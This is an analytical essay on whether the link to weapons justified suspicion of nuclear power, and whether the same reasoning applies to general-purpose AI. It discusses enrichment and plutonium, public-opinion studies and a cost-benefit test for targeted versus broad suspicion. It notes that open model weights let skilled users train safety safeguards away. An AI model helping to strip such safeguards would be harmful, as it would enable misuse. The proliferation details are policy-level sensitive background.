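# Whether the link to weapons justified suspicion of civilian nuclear power, and whether it justifies suspicion of general-purpose AI

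## Background: reactors, bombs and general-purpose AI

Civilian nuclear power generates electricity from nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. It shares its origins with the atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942. The US Department of Energy's *Beyond Oppenheimer* (2023) recounts how engineers went on to build both the wartime bomb and a small reactor in Idaho that lit four light bulbs in 1951.

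According to Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), officials and analysts have feared since the 1940s that reactors would lead to proliferation, the pursuit or acquisition of nuclear weapons by states that lack them. Defenders of nuclear power often treat the public's version of this fear as a confusion, in which people transfer their dread of the bomb to power stations.

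The officials and the defenders are talking about different things. A mental association is a tendency to judge reactors by feelings about bombs. The material link consists of the materials, equipment, skills or cover that a state gets from a civilian programme and can use for weapons. Either could exist without the other.

The first question is whether the link to the bomb justified suspicion of nuclear power. The second is whether the same reasoning holds for general-purpose AI. Developers of general-purpose AI train one model to do many kinds of task, which may include some that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. The answers may differ for broad suspicion, which is distrust of every use of a technology because some uses are dangerous, and targeted suspicion, which is distrust of only the parts, users or activities that carry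 most of the danger.

### Dual use and separability

Both technologies are dual use. In the narrow sense, used in export control, the term describes items with both civilian and military uses. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a think-tank brief on advanced AI, takes this definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries. In the broad sense, used in wider debate, the term covers anything with a harmless main purpose and a possible harmful use that its makers did not intend, as *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) explains. Reactor fuel fits the narrow sense, but the broad one is necessary for AI because the worry extends to criminals and lone attackers as well as armies.

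Ammonium nitrate is a common fertiliser and also an ingredient of explosives, which both quarries and terrorists use. A government can require manufacturers to blend in limestone, which makes the fertiliser harder to detonate but leaves less nitrogen in each bag. It can also steer farmers towards other sources of nitrogen, or license buyers and look for odd purchases. How well these measures work depends on separability, the degree to which people can have the useful part of a technology without the dangerous part. Fertiliser is fairly separable. Separation has drawbacks, and a determined bomb-maker can sometimes undo the blending, but nobody has to distrust farming itself.

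### Fission and the two weapon materials

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7% is uranium-235, the variety (or isotope) that readily sustains a chain reaction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *What is a Chain Reaction?* explains that when a uranium-235 nucleus splits, its fragments fly off at high speed and heat whatever they hit, and a few neutrons escape. If some of those neutrons split more uranium-235 nuclei, which release neutrons in turn, the reaction keeps going.

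Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Commercial power reactors use fuel enriched to roughly 3 to 5%, according to the US Department of Energy, and weapons use uranium enriched to over 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, sets the line between low and high enrichment at 20% in its safeguards glossary. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants separate them by their slight difference in mass. They now usually do this by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges, a process that can physically continue past 5%.

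Plutonium, the other weapon material, exists in nature only in traces. It forms in reactors when a uranium-238 nucleus captures a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. Every reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel therefore makes some, even if its operators don't want it. In used fuel, the plutonium is mixed with uranium and intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms. Reprocessing separates it chemically, which is possible because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but the radiation forces operators to work by remote control behind heavy shielding.

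Enrichment and reprocessing both have civilian uses. Miller notes that a country may enrich uranium to fuel its own reactors, and may reprocess used fuel to reduce waste and recycle the plutonium.

A bomb takes little material. The IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn various materials into finished metal bomb parts:

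| Starting material | Where a civilian programme might hold it | Time to finished metal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | Rarely; some research facilities | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium or highly enriched uranium compounds, not irradiated | Reprocessing plants; some research-reactor fuel supply | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | Used-fuel stores at reactors | 1–3 months |
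| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | Fresh power-reactor fuel; natural uranium stocks | 3–12 months |

These planning figures for inspectors assume that the necessary plants already exist, that the state has tested the processes and that the rest of the weapon is ready. A country with power reactors but no enrichment or reprocessing plant is much further from a weapon than the bottom rows suggest, though a country with one of those plants may not be.

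### Power reactors, research reactors and bombs

A power reactor uses fission to boil water, and the steam drives a generator. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a typical reactor holds around 60 tons of uranium in thousands of long metal rods, and only about three tons of that is uranium-235. The radiation safety officer Peter Caracappa told PBS in *What is the difference between the nuclear material in a bomb* that operators want each generation of neutrons to cause as many fissions as the one before. The power falls if the reactor absorbs too many neutrons and rises if it absorbs too few.

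Research reactors are built to produce neutrons, which scientists use to study materials and to make radioactive isotopes for medicine. Liou and Tang, in *What are Research Reactors?*, count around 220 of them in 54 countries. Most produce no more than 100 megawatts of heat, compared with 3,000 for a large power reactor, but their fuel can still pose a proliferation risk. It typically contains up to 20% uranium-235, and a few reactors still run on fuel of about 90%, according to the IAEA's *Research reactors purpose and future*. Operators have reduced the risk by converting 71 research reactors to low-enriched fuel since 1978, World Nuclear News reports in *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors*.

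Miller uses "nuclear energy programme" to mean power reactors that are operating or under construction. A state can have a research reactor without such a programme, so a finding that power reactors rarely lead to weapons would not show whether research reactors do.

No power reactor can explode like a nuclear bomb. A bomb must bring nearly pure weapon material together and multiply the fissions many times over within about a millionth of a second, before the heat blows the material apart. In a power reactor, most of the uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons without sustaining the reaction. The usual designs also depend on water to slow the neutrons, which makes each generation of fissions far too slow for a nuclear blast. If the power rises out of control, the core overheats, melts or bursts long before it could release as much energy as a bomb. Reactors can still fail disastrously.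 The fuel at Fukushima melted in 2011 after a tsunami, and steam and chemical explosions can scatter radioactive material over a wide area.

Opponents of nuclear weapons and promoters of reactors agree that a power reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb. *Trick Question* (2023), published by PSR Arizona, a physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, gives the low enrichment of power-reactor fuel as one reason. The Department of Energy's nuclear office, which promotes reactors, in effect gives the same reason. (It doesn't apply to a research reactor using 90% enriched fuel, where the design of the core has to prevent such an explosion.) The department's page also calls reactors and weapons "completely different", but it compares only the devices. It omits that the same enrichment technology can serve both and that power reactors make plutonium.

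### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments knew about the overlap from the start; an American government report described it in 1946. The policy that spread reactors around the world anyway began with US President Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. *Atoms for Peace* (Eisenhower, 1953) proposed that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium and other fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would guard the stock and allocate it to agriculture, medicine and above all electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world".

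He reasoned that the knowledge would spread anyway, perhaps eventually to every country, and that each kilogram of material given to the agency would leave one less for bombs. He also saw it as an advantage that the plan could begin without a complete system of worldwide inspection, which the powers had failed to agree on. But this meant sending material out before anyone could fully check what became of it.

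The shared stockpile never amounted to much. Instead, civilian nuclear cooperation grew, meaning the transfer of nuclear technology, material or knowledge between states for declared peaceful purposes, mostly under agreements between pairs of governments. Recipients promised peaceful use in return for help. India's case is typical of the early terms. Canada agreed in 1955 to supply a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water, a form of water that allows a reactor to run on unenriched uranium. The reactor later made most of the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Indian Nuclear Program* (2018).

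The agency opened in 1957 as the IAEA. It promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and runs safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material from those uses.

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which governments began signing in July 1968, made the promise of peaceful use a general rule. States that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 agree never to acquire one and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. States that had exploded one before 1967 agree not to help others acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate towards disarmament.

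In return, Article 4 gives the others an "inalienable right" to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and a right to take part in the exchange of equipment and knowledge. The article does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. Miller thinks the right can include both, and he cites critics who call it a giant loophole because a state can invoke it while acquiring the plants that produce weapon material.

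### General-purpose AI models and their weights

Unlike a chess program, a general-purpose AI model can summarise a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, because its developers trained it on vast and varied data, including text and images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), produced by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers train these models.

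The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units connected to one another. Its weights are numbers that set the strength of each connection. In pre-training, the first stage, developers run enormous quantities of data through the network, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by training it further on selected examples or by rewarding the answers that people prefer. They can also train it to refuse dangerous requests. Finally, they build the model into a system such as a chatbot, where they can add filters that block harmful questions and answers.

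A model gains much of its knowledge early in training and developers add most of the safeguards late, which matters once other people have the weights. With closed weights, users reach the model only through the developer's own service, where the developer can monitor them, improve the filters or withdraw access. With open weights, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most models called "open source" are only open-weight, since their developers keep back the training data and process. The weights are still enough for misuse, because a user with suitable expertise and hardware can train the safeguards away and pass on the altered copy.

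Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. A company can open a closed model later, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Guards can weigh plutonium and lock it up, whereas anyone who has a file of model weights can copy it almost for free.

There are still good reasons to release weights. Tse and colleagues list outside scrutiny, safety research, privacy and wider access for poorer countries among the benefits. Keeping weights closed may also delay access to advanced capabilities less than expected, since advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

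It is much harder to say whether AI resembles fertiliser. The *International AI Safety Report* observes that systems which write working code also help to create malware, so the same ability can be both useful and dangerous. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a preprint on coordination failures, goes furthest, calling AI's civilian and military applications "completely inseparable". It classes nuclear technology as partly separable, because power stations use low-enriched uranium and inspectors can monitor enrichment levels.

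That is a strong claim, and its two halves need to be tested separately. A plant that makes reactor fuel can go on to make weapon material, so separating civilian from military nuclear work depends partly on continued inspection. For AI, the claim concerns civilian and military applications as a whole. Even if no one can separate the two, developers might still be able to keep a particular dangerous capability, such as detailed help with a pathogen, out of a model that remains useful for nearly everything else.

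## The claim that the link was irrational, and how to test it

The most developed argument that fear of nuclear power is irrational comes from Spencer Weart, a physicist and historian who ran the Center for History of Physics at the American Institute of Physics for over three decades. He set it out in two books, the later of them *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* (2012), and went over it again in an interview with Pethokoukis, in *My chat (+transcript) with Spencer Weart on the history of nuclear energy*. Laid out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

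1. The hydrogen bomb gave people good reason to fear nuclear war and its fallout.
2. They could do almost nothing about nuclear war, and most of them stopped thinking about it.
3. They redirected the fear to power reactors, which also involve radiation.
4. Reactors do much less harm than other things people put up with, including coal smoke.

If all four premises hold, people fear reactors more than reactors deserve, and they do so because of something else.

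### Weart's displaced fear

Weart points out that a hydrogen bomb was about a thousand times as powerful as the first atomic bombs, so hiding under a school desk no longer made sense, and that its fallout could reach people a thousand miles away. An American test in the Pacific in 1954 made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill, and a worldwide protest movement followed. Its leaders mainly wanted to prevent nuclear war, but they campaigned against fallout from tests because it threatened everyone where they lived and got into mothers' milk and children's teeth. The campaign relied on the assumption that if millions of people each receive a tiny dose of radiation, some of them will die from it. Weart regards that assumption as scientifically unsettled.

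In 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to move their nuclear tests underground. The arms race went on, but the movement against testing collapsed because it had focused on fallout. Power reactors were just coming into service, and some of the same people and organisations began to use the same argument about low doses of radiation against them.

Weart suggests, with some caution, that this was displacement, which means redirecting a feeling from a threat one cannot face to an easier target. He compares it to being locked in a room with a man who has a flamethrower and getting upset when somebody lights a match. Displacement is much harder to establish than the movement of people and arguments from the campaign against weapons to the campaign against reactors, which historians can check. Campaigners who believed that small doses of radiation kill would have objected to reactors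 anyway, because reactors release small doses. They may have been wrong about the doses, but that would be a scientific mistake rather than a transferred emotion.

Some of the distrust Weart describes also had a better basis than imagery. He says the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, concealed the harm its bomb tests did in Nevada. The same agency promoted reactors, so anyone who concluded that its assurances about them needed checking was reasoning from its record.

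### Pinker and the Breakthrough Institute

Other writers make the charge of irrationality without drawing on Weart's history. The psychologist Steven Pinker, with Joshua Goldstein and Staffan Qvist, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2019 that progress depends on overcoming "an irrational dread among the public and many activists". *Nuclear Cognition* (de Kirby and Nordhaus, 2022) quotes the line as typical of nuclear advocates. *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate*, a New Atlantis essay critical of Pinker, reports that he has also attributed the public's reluctance to "unfounded fears". Neither phrase mentions weapons. Pinker's complaint is about dread in general, and whether it is justified would depend on the safety of reactors even if nobody had ever built a bomb.

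*Nuclear Cognition* comes from the Breakthrough Institute, a research centre that advocates more nuclear power. In it, De Kirby and Nordhaus describe the public as "apt to conflate nuclear energy with nuclear weapons". They cite a 2015 study in which "war" and "bomb" were among the most common things people associated with nuclear energy. They also cite 1978 research by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, in which people rated a range of hazards and nuclear power got the highest combined score for dread and for seeming unknown, by a wide margin.

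But they call nuclear fears "neither innate nor irrational but rather contingent and contextual", and much of their evidence suggests that the bomb explains only part of the opposition to nuclear power. In a 2016 University of Texas poll, opponents of nuclear power were more likely to name local radiation or waste storage than a meltdown as their greatest concern. A large meta-analysis found that the benefits and costs people see in nuclear power predict their acceptance of it better than the risks they see.

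The timing of changes in public opinion is also hard to explain mainly by the bomb. According to de Kirby and Nordhaus, 70 to 80% of Americans supported nuclear energy until 1977–78, more than twenty years after the hydrogen-bomb tests began. Some polls in the later 1980s put support below 40%, and in 2019 Gallup and Pew both found an even split. *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) puts it at 77%. Pollsters word their questions differently, and people are more favourable when a question mentions electricity, so Bisconti's figure may not be comparable with Gallup's. Even so, support has changed a great deal during a period when the bomb was always present. De Kirby and Nordhaus connect the changes to accidents, energy prices and the positions of political leaders. An association with bombs might make people quicker to turn against reactors after an accident,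 but it can't explain the timing of the shifts.

### The reply from Lifton and Oreskes

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes (2019) argue that advocates of nuclear power are the irrational ones, because they dismiss a real danger. The gravest part of that danger, in their view, is that nuclear power will supply material for weapons, through enrichment and the plutonium in used fuel. They add that the chance of getting this material makes reactors a tempting target for terrorists. The world had more than 450 reactors when they wrote. They expected many times that number if governments embraced nuclear power as a rescue from climate change, and they conclude that "to be fearful of such a development is rational."

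That sentence is about a much larger fleet of reactors, and about terrorism as well as weapons programmes. It doesn't vindicate every fear of the reactor down the road. (They defend the fear of radiation separately, on the grounds that exposure can cause illness years later.)

Their argument about weapons has two problems. They write as though enriched uranium came from reactors, when it comes from separate enrichment plants. More importantly, they say that wherever nuclear power is extensive there is a "possibility" of its becoming weaponised, but they don't estimate how large that possibility is. Many other industries, including fertiliser production, could also help to make weapons, so a possibility alone doesn't show that the fear is proportionate.

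The historian Gordin (2012) raises a related objection in *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, his review of Weart's book of the same title. Weart had written that "nuclear reactors were lit by the reflected glare of nuclear weapons". Gordin answers that reactors and weapons have more in common than images. Reactors make the plutonium for warheads, the uranium for both comes from the same mines, and the American agencies that promoted reactors also manufactured bombs.

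These connections don't all matter equally, since a supply of plutonium might bring a country nearer to a bomb and a shared mine doesn't. But Gordin has found a gap in Weart's argument. According to Gordin, Weart defends reactors as safer than chemical plants and other sources of energy, more tightly regulated and less damaging to health. A reactor could be all of these things and still help a government get a bomb.

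### What the survey experiments measured

If people transfer their feelings about bombs to reactors, their attitudes to the two should be connected. Scholars had long assumed this connection without testing it systematically. Baron and Herzog (2020), in *Public Opinion on Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons*, tested it with two survey experiments, in which researchers randomly vary what respondents read or see. In the first, with a nationally representative sample of 904 Americans, attitudes to civilian and military nuclear technology were related. In the second, with 1,003 participants, persuasive information about weapons changed people's opinions of nuclear energy, and vice versa.

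Baron and Herzog call the second experiment exploratory, and they say only that attitudes to weapons "may even drive" attitudes to energy. The connection between the two attitudes looks fairly solid. Baron found it again in a later multi-stage experiment (*Dynamic Constraint and the Politics of Nuclear Attitudes*, 2022), and he argues that campaigners for and against nuclear power have historically tried to weaken or strengthen it.

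Weart's account predicts a connection between the attitudes, but one would also expect a connection if people were reasoning about the material link. Even without any transferred emotion, someone who believes that reactors help governments get bombs ought to think less of reactors after reading about the horrors of nuclear war, because what reactors might lead to now looks worse.

Researchers could try to distinguish emotional spillover from concern about proliferation by asking about reactors in different countries. France already has nuclear weapons, so a new power reactor there can hardly help it acquire them. If reading about nuclear war lowered support for a French reactor as much as for one in a country without the bomb, that would suggest that feelings about the weapons were spilling over onto reactors. A much larger drop for the country without the bomb would suggest that respondents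 were thinking about proliferation.

Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019), in *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, used a different method, which was to hide the names of the energy sources from half the respondents. They asked 1,226 Americans to design a US electricity supply that would cut carbon dioxide emissions. Respondents moved sliders to set the share of each source, including solar, wind, coal, gas and nuclear, and saw how many people might die from pollution or accidents as a result. Half saw the sources' names, and the other half saw "Technology 1", "Technology 2" and so on, according to Johnson in *Are You Biased Against Nuclear Power?*. Everyone saw the death toll of the worst accident in each technology's history, as Dove and Clark (2019) explain in *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Use*, so hiding nuclear power's name did not make it look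 safer by also hiding the deaths from Chernobyl.

Respondents who saw the word "nuclear" gave nuclear power a share of the country's electricity 6.6 percentage points smaller than those who didn't. Abdulla and colleagues put the effect at 40% less nuclear generation in 2050, which Johnson translates into about 40 fewer reactors. If both figures describe the same choices, respondents still gave nuclear power roughly 10% of the supply when they saw its name, compared with roughly 16% when they didn't.

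Abdulla and colleagues attribute the gap to dread, but they measured the effect of everything the word "nuclear" brings to mind beyond the risks shown on the screen. The screen covered only environmental and accident risks, so one respondent could have been thinking of Hiroshima, another of a power station that opened ten years late, and a third of the spread of weapons. Hiding the name removes true information as well as false. If people had to choose building insulation from fire-safety statistics alone, many would pick asbestos. Fewer would pick it once they saw the label, and few people would call that change irrational.

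The question was about the United States, which has had nuclear weapons since 1945, so another American power station would do little to spread them, except perhaps through exports or example. A respondent who cut nuclear power because of bombs therefore probably had a weak reason in this case. But the experiment can't show how many respondents did that, or how much of the 40% came from them.

### Three beliefs about reactors and bombs

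Much of the disagreement comes from treating three different beliefs as one:

- **Power reactors can explode like nuclear bombs.** This is a claim about physics, and it is false.
- **Thinking about bombs makes reactors feel dangerous.** This is the mental association, and surveys can test it. Baron and Herzog's results support it, though they also fit people reasoning about proliferation.
- **Reactors help states to get bombs.** This is the material link, and only engineering, history and statistics can test it.

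A physicist could know that no power reactor will explode like a bomb, still feel uneasy near one because of photographs of Hiroshima, and separately think that selling reactors to a particular government is a bad idea. Correcting someone's mistaken belief about explosions would not address the worry about that government, and measuring people's unease would not show whether the sale was dangerous.

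For the same reason, the origin of a fear doesn't settle whether it is correct. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. A child who won't touch a snake because of a fairy tale has a poor reason, but the snake may be venomous.

The origin of a fear affects how much weight other people should give it. If people would have feared reactors no matter how reactors behaved, then the fact that millions are afraid is no evidence that reactors are dangerous. Weart's history can establish no more than this. It removes one already weak reason for believing in the danger, but does not affect any evidence about plutonium or enrichment.

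The same goes for confidence in nuclear power, which also has a history. Weart says that governments promoted the peaceful atom so energetically in the 1950s partly because they were worried by how frightened their publics were. That isn't an argument against reactors either. Lifton and Oreskes come close to arguing against reactors from their origins when they dismiss as "false hope" the idea that a technology designed for destruction could be made to enhance life. Many useful things began as weapons research, and whether reactors are among them depends on what they do now.

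### A test for justified suspicion

A better test compares what suspicion prevents with what it costs. Suspicion here means distrust that changes what people do, for instance by leading them to inspect, license or refuse something. Private unease that changes nothing also prevents nothing. Suspicion is justified when

p × S × a > B

where:

- **p** is the added probability of the harm, meaning how much likelier it is over a given period with the technology than without it. If a government would have built a bomb by other means anyway, its reactor adds nothing to p.
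- **S** is the severity of the harm if it happens, measured for example in deaths.
- **a** is the share of the expected harm (p × S) that the suspicion would avert. Refusing to sell a reactor averts little if another supplier steps in, and a can even be negative if the refusal drives a government to build plants that no inspector ever visits.
- **B** is the benefits lost because of the suspicion. It includes the cost of any inspections and the harm done by whatever people use instead. It has to be in the same unit as S.

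Much of the quarrel over nuclear power is about B, so the two sides could agree about proliferation and still reach opposite conclusions. Weart says that Japan and Germany shut down reactors after the Fukushima accident and burned coal instead, which he estimates caused about 40,000 deaths. On that view, B is large. Lifton and Oreskes reply that coal is on its way out and that nuclear power should be compared with renewables. By their figures, electricity in 2019 cost about $100 per megawatt-hour from nuclear power, $50 from solar and $30 to $40 from onshore wind. If countries can replace reactors with something cheaper and safer, B is close to zero, and even a small added risk of weapons justifies giving reactors up.

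Two invented cases show how the test works. Suppose that easy access to ammonium nitrate fertiliser adds two percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100 people. The expected harm is two deaths a year. Now suppose that a government with hostile neighbours wants a research reactor. Over 30 years, the reactor would add five percentage points to the chance that the government gets a bomb, and a bomb in that region would bring a 2% chance of a nuclear strike that kills a million people. The added probability of a strike is 5% times 2%, or one in a thousand, so the expected harm is 1,000 deaths. In the table, every $10 million of cost is converted to one life so that all the figures are in the same unit.

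| Measure | Expected harm (p × S) | Share averted (a) | Harm averted | Benefits lost (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License fertiliser buyers | 2 | 50% | 1 | 0.3 |
| Ban the fertiliser | 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 6 |
| Supply the reactor with low-enriched fuel and inspections | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 10 |
| Refuse to supply the reactor | 1,000 | 70% | 700 | 100 |

Licensing fertiliser buyers passes the test, but a ban fails because farmers would pay far more for substitutes than the extra safety is worth. Inspecting the reactor and refusing to supply it both pass. However, when a less strict measure is available, the extra safety from a stricter one should also outweigh the extra benefits lost. Refusing the reactor averts 100 more deaths than inspecting it but loses benefits worth 90 more lives, so it is only slightly better. If the government could buy a reactor elsewhere on laxer terms, refusal would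 be the worse choice.

In real cases nobody knows these numbers well. The New Atlantis points out that published estimates of the deaths from Chernobyl range from 200 to 985,000, largely because the people making them disagree about which deaths to count. It uses the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term "trans-science" for questions like this that science alone cannot answer. The chance that a reactor sold today leads to a war in 20 years is much harder to estimate than the death toll of an accident that has already happened.

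The test is still useful because it can be run backwards to find how large p would have to be. With the other numbers unchanged, inspecting the research reactor is worthwhile if the reactor adds more than a 1-in-60,000 chance of a nuclear strike. Refusal is better than inspection only if that chance is above about 1 in 1,100, which is close to the original guess of 1 in 1,000. Inspection would therefore still be worthwhile if the guess were 50 times too high, but refusal would no longer be the better choice if it were even modestly too high.

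### Broad and targeted suspicion

Inspecting one research reactor is targeted suspicion, and so is refusing to supply it while still selling to other countries. Broad suspicion would apply to every reactor. Opinion research rarely distinguishes the two. Biten Butorac, Nicoli and Lalli (2026) observe that much of it treats nuclear power as a single thing to support or oppose. Someone who would welcome a power station at home but never sell an enrichment plant to a military government has to give one answer covering both.

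A rare harm can justify targeted suspicion without justifying broad suspicion, because suspicion has drawbacks wherever it applies but prevents harm only where there is a risk. Suppose that 50 countries want power reactors. In three of them, the reactors would cause an expected 1,000 deaths each by making a nuclear war more likely, and in the other 47 they would add no risk. Going without reactors would do each country harm equivalent to 150 deaths, through dirtier or more expensive electricity. Refusing all 50 would avert at most 3,000 deaths and do harm equivalent to 7,500, while refusing only the three would avert the same number and do harm equivalent to 450.

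This assumes that somebody can pick out the three dangerous countries. Suppose officials can only narrow the list to ten, including two of the three. Refusing those ten would avert 2,000 deaths and lose 1,500 lives' worth of benefits, so even rather imprecise targeting does more good than harm. Refusing the other 40 as well would avert another 1,000 deaths but lose another 6,000 lives' worth of benefits. The harm from the country they missed would have to be six times as large to justify that.

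If officials could not tell the countries apart, they could only refuse all of them or none, and refusing all of them would be right if the expected harm were more than two and a half times as large. Broad suspicion can therefore be reasonable when the danger is severe and nobody can tell where it lies, or when people would lose little by giving up the technology. For nuclear power, much depends on whether the danger comes from reactors in general or from particular plants, materials and governments that an outsider can recognise in time.

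## How a civilian programme can bring a state closer to a bomb

Refusing to sell a country reactors prevents a bomb only if the reactors would have helped it get one. Miller distinguishes three ways a civilian programme might help. It can provide the means to make a weapon, such as plants, fuel and trained people. It can create a motive, if the people who run it come to want a weapons programme. It can also provide cover, a peaceful explanation for equipment that would otherwise look military.

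Miller draws different predictions from means, motive and cover. If civilian programmes provide means, states that have them should start and complete weapons programmes more often. If they provide a motive, those states should start weapons programmes more often but not complete them more often. Cover should only help governments that have already decided to build a bomb, by making it harder for other countries to object in time.

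### Enriching uranium beyond reactor fuel

Reactor fuel with 5% uranium-235 sounds a long way from the 93% that weapon designers are said to prefer, but most of the effort comes before the 5%. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. To reach 5%, an enrichment plant has to remove roughly 860 of the uranium-238 atoms. To get from there to 93%, it has to remove only about 132 more. (This is simplified, because real plants also lose some uranium-235 in their waste.)

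Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, which depend on both the amount of uranium and how far the plant separates it. In May 2026 the physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, worked out how many units it takes to make one kilogram of 93% uranium if the plant makes reactor fuel on the way:

| Stage | Uranium going in | Uranium coming out | Separative work | Share of the total |
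|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium to 5% fuel | about 232 kg | 19.7 kg | 143.6 units | 71% |
| 5% fuel to 93% | 19.7 kg | 1 kg | 58.0 units | 29% |

The second stage takes less work because much less uranium is left to process. *Uranium Enrichment*, published by the World Nuclear Association, the nuclear industry's trade body, gives the small extra effort this stage needs as the reason governments treat enrichment plants as sensitive and supervise them tightly.

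The 71% figure leaves out the design and manufacture of the weapon, and it matters only to a country that has an enrichment plant. A power station alone therefore does not put a country 71% of the way to a bomb. Most countries with reactors buy their fuel already enriched and have no machines to enrich it further. Four companies, based in France, Russia, China and Western Europe, have nearly all of the world's commercial enrichment capacity, according to the World Nuclear Association. Japan and Brazil have modest plants, and India, Pakistan and Iran have small ones.

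If a country enriches its own uranium, its civilian needs can justify a plant far larger than a weapons programme would require. Holdren calculates that one large reactor uses about 20 tonnes of fuel a year, which takes some 146,000 units of separative work to produce. That is many times what a government would need for a few weapons. Some advanced reactors work best with fuel of nearly 20% uranium-235, and operators who made that fuel would already have done even more of the enrichment needed for a bomb.

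### Separating plutonium from used fuel

A government that wants a bomb and has an ordinary power reactor already has plenty of plutonium but can't get at it.

A large light-water reactor, the most common kind, discharges about 25 tonnes of used fuel a year. That fuel contains up to 290 kg of plutonium, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Plutonium*, which is up to about 36 times the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg. In Hansard (1977), the record of the British Parliament, a minister gives a higher figure of 350 kg for a reactor of the same size, but he assumed that the reactor ran continuously.

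A state can't use this plutonium until a reprocessing plant has separated it from the rest of the used fuel. Plutonium makes up only about 1% of the fuel, and collecting 8 kg would mean processing roughly 700 kg of intensely radioactive material. Holdren considers reprocessing more demanding, more dangerous and harder to hide than enrichment. Iran has a large power reactor but no reprocessing plant, so he regards uranium as its only current option.

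Miller reports that Henry Sokolski, who runs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC) in Washington, has called light-water reactors "nuclear bomb starter kits". The phrase makes a power station sound much closer to a weapon than it is, because it omits a condition that his own centre has stated. NPEC (2004) described the fresh and used fuel of these reactors as quite useful to would-be bomb makers "if they have reprocessing or uranium enrichment plants".

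Some countries have separated large amounts of plutonium, mainly to recycle it as fuel. At the end of 2024 Britain held about 140 tonnes, France owned about 99 and Russia had about 66, according to the World Nuclear Association. Those three already had nuclear weapons, so their stocks add little to proliferation unless somebody steals from them. Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it had about 8.6 tonnes at home, which is more than 1,000 significant quantities, and another 35.8 tonnes in Britain and France. On Miller's classification, Japan has never pursued a bomb. Its stock shows that a civilian programme can take a country a long way technically towards a bomb without the country going on to build one.

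### The dispute over reactor-grade plutonium

Even after reprocessing, plutonium from a power station differs from plutonium made for weapons. Fuel normally stays in a power reactor for about three years, compared with a few months in a military one. In those three years, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs more neutrons and turns into heavier isotopes, mainly plutonium-240. These give off extra heat and stray neutrons, which make the material harder to handle and a weapon less predictable. The World Nuclear Association calls plutonium reactor-grade when at least 19% of it is plutonium-240. Weapons-grade plutonium contains less than 8%.

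Experts disagree about how much protection this gives. *Explosive Properties of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* (Mark, von Hippel and Lyman, 2009; first published in 1993) examined whether terrorists or a state close to the nuclear threshold could make a bomb with a "significantly damaging yield" from light-water reactor fuel. J. Carson Mark had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, from 1947 to 1972. Miller cites the article to support the view that light-water reactors produce plutonium usable in weapons.

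The US government has taken the same position. The Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) states that "virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes" can serve in a weapon, though some are less convenient or efficient than others. In a study of surplus plutonium, the National Academy of Sciences called the extra difficulties "not prohibitive". It judged that a new nuclear state could count on an explosion of at least one to a few kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). Even one kiloton, about a fifteenth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, would devastate the centre of a city.

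George Stanford, writing for The Science Council, calls the worry "overblown" and traces it partly to the article by Mark and colleagues and partly to an American test in 1962. The department had presented that test as proof that reactor-grade plutonium explodes. But the plutonium came from British Magnox reactors, and the World Nuclear Association says it evidently contained less plutonium-240 than the present definition of reactor-grade requires. DeVolpi, in an American Physical Society newsletter in 2015, objected that the department would say only that the yield was between zero and 20 kilotons, which is too vague to establish much. He also argued that none of the nine nuclear-armed states would waste money on warheads with a small and unreliable yield.

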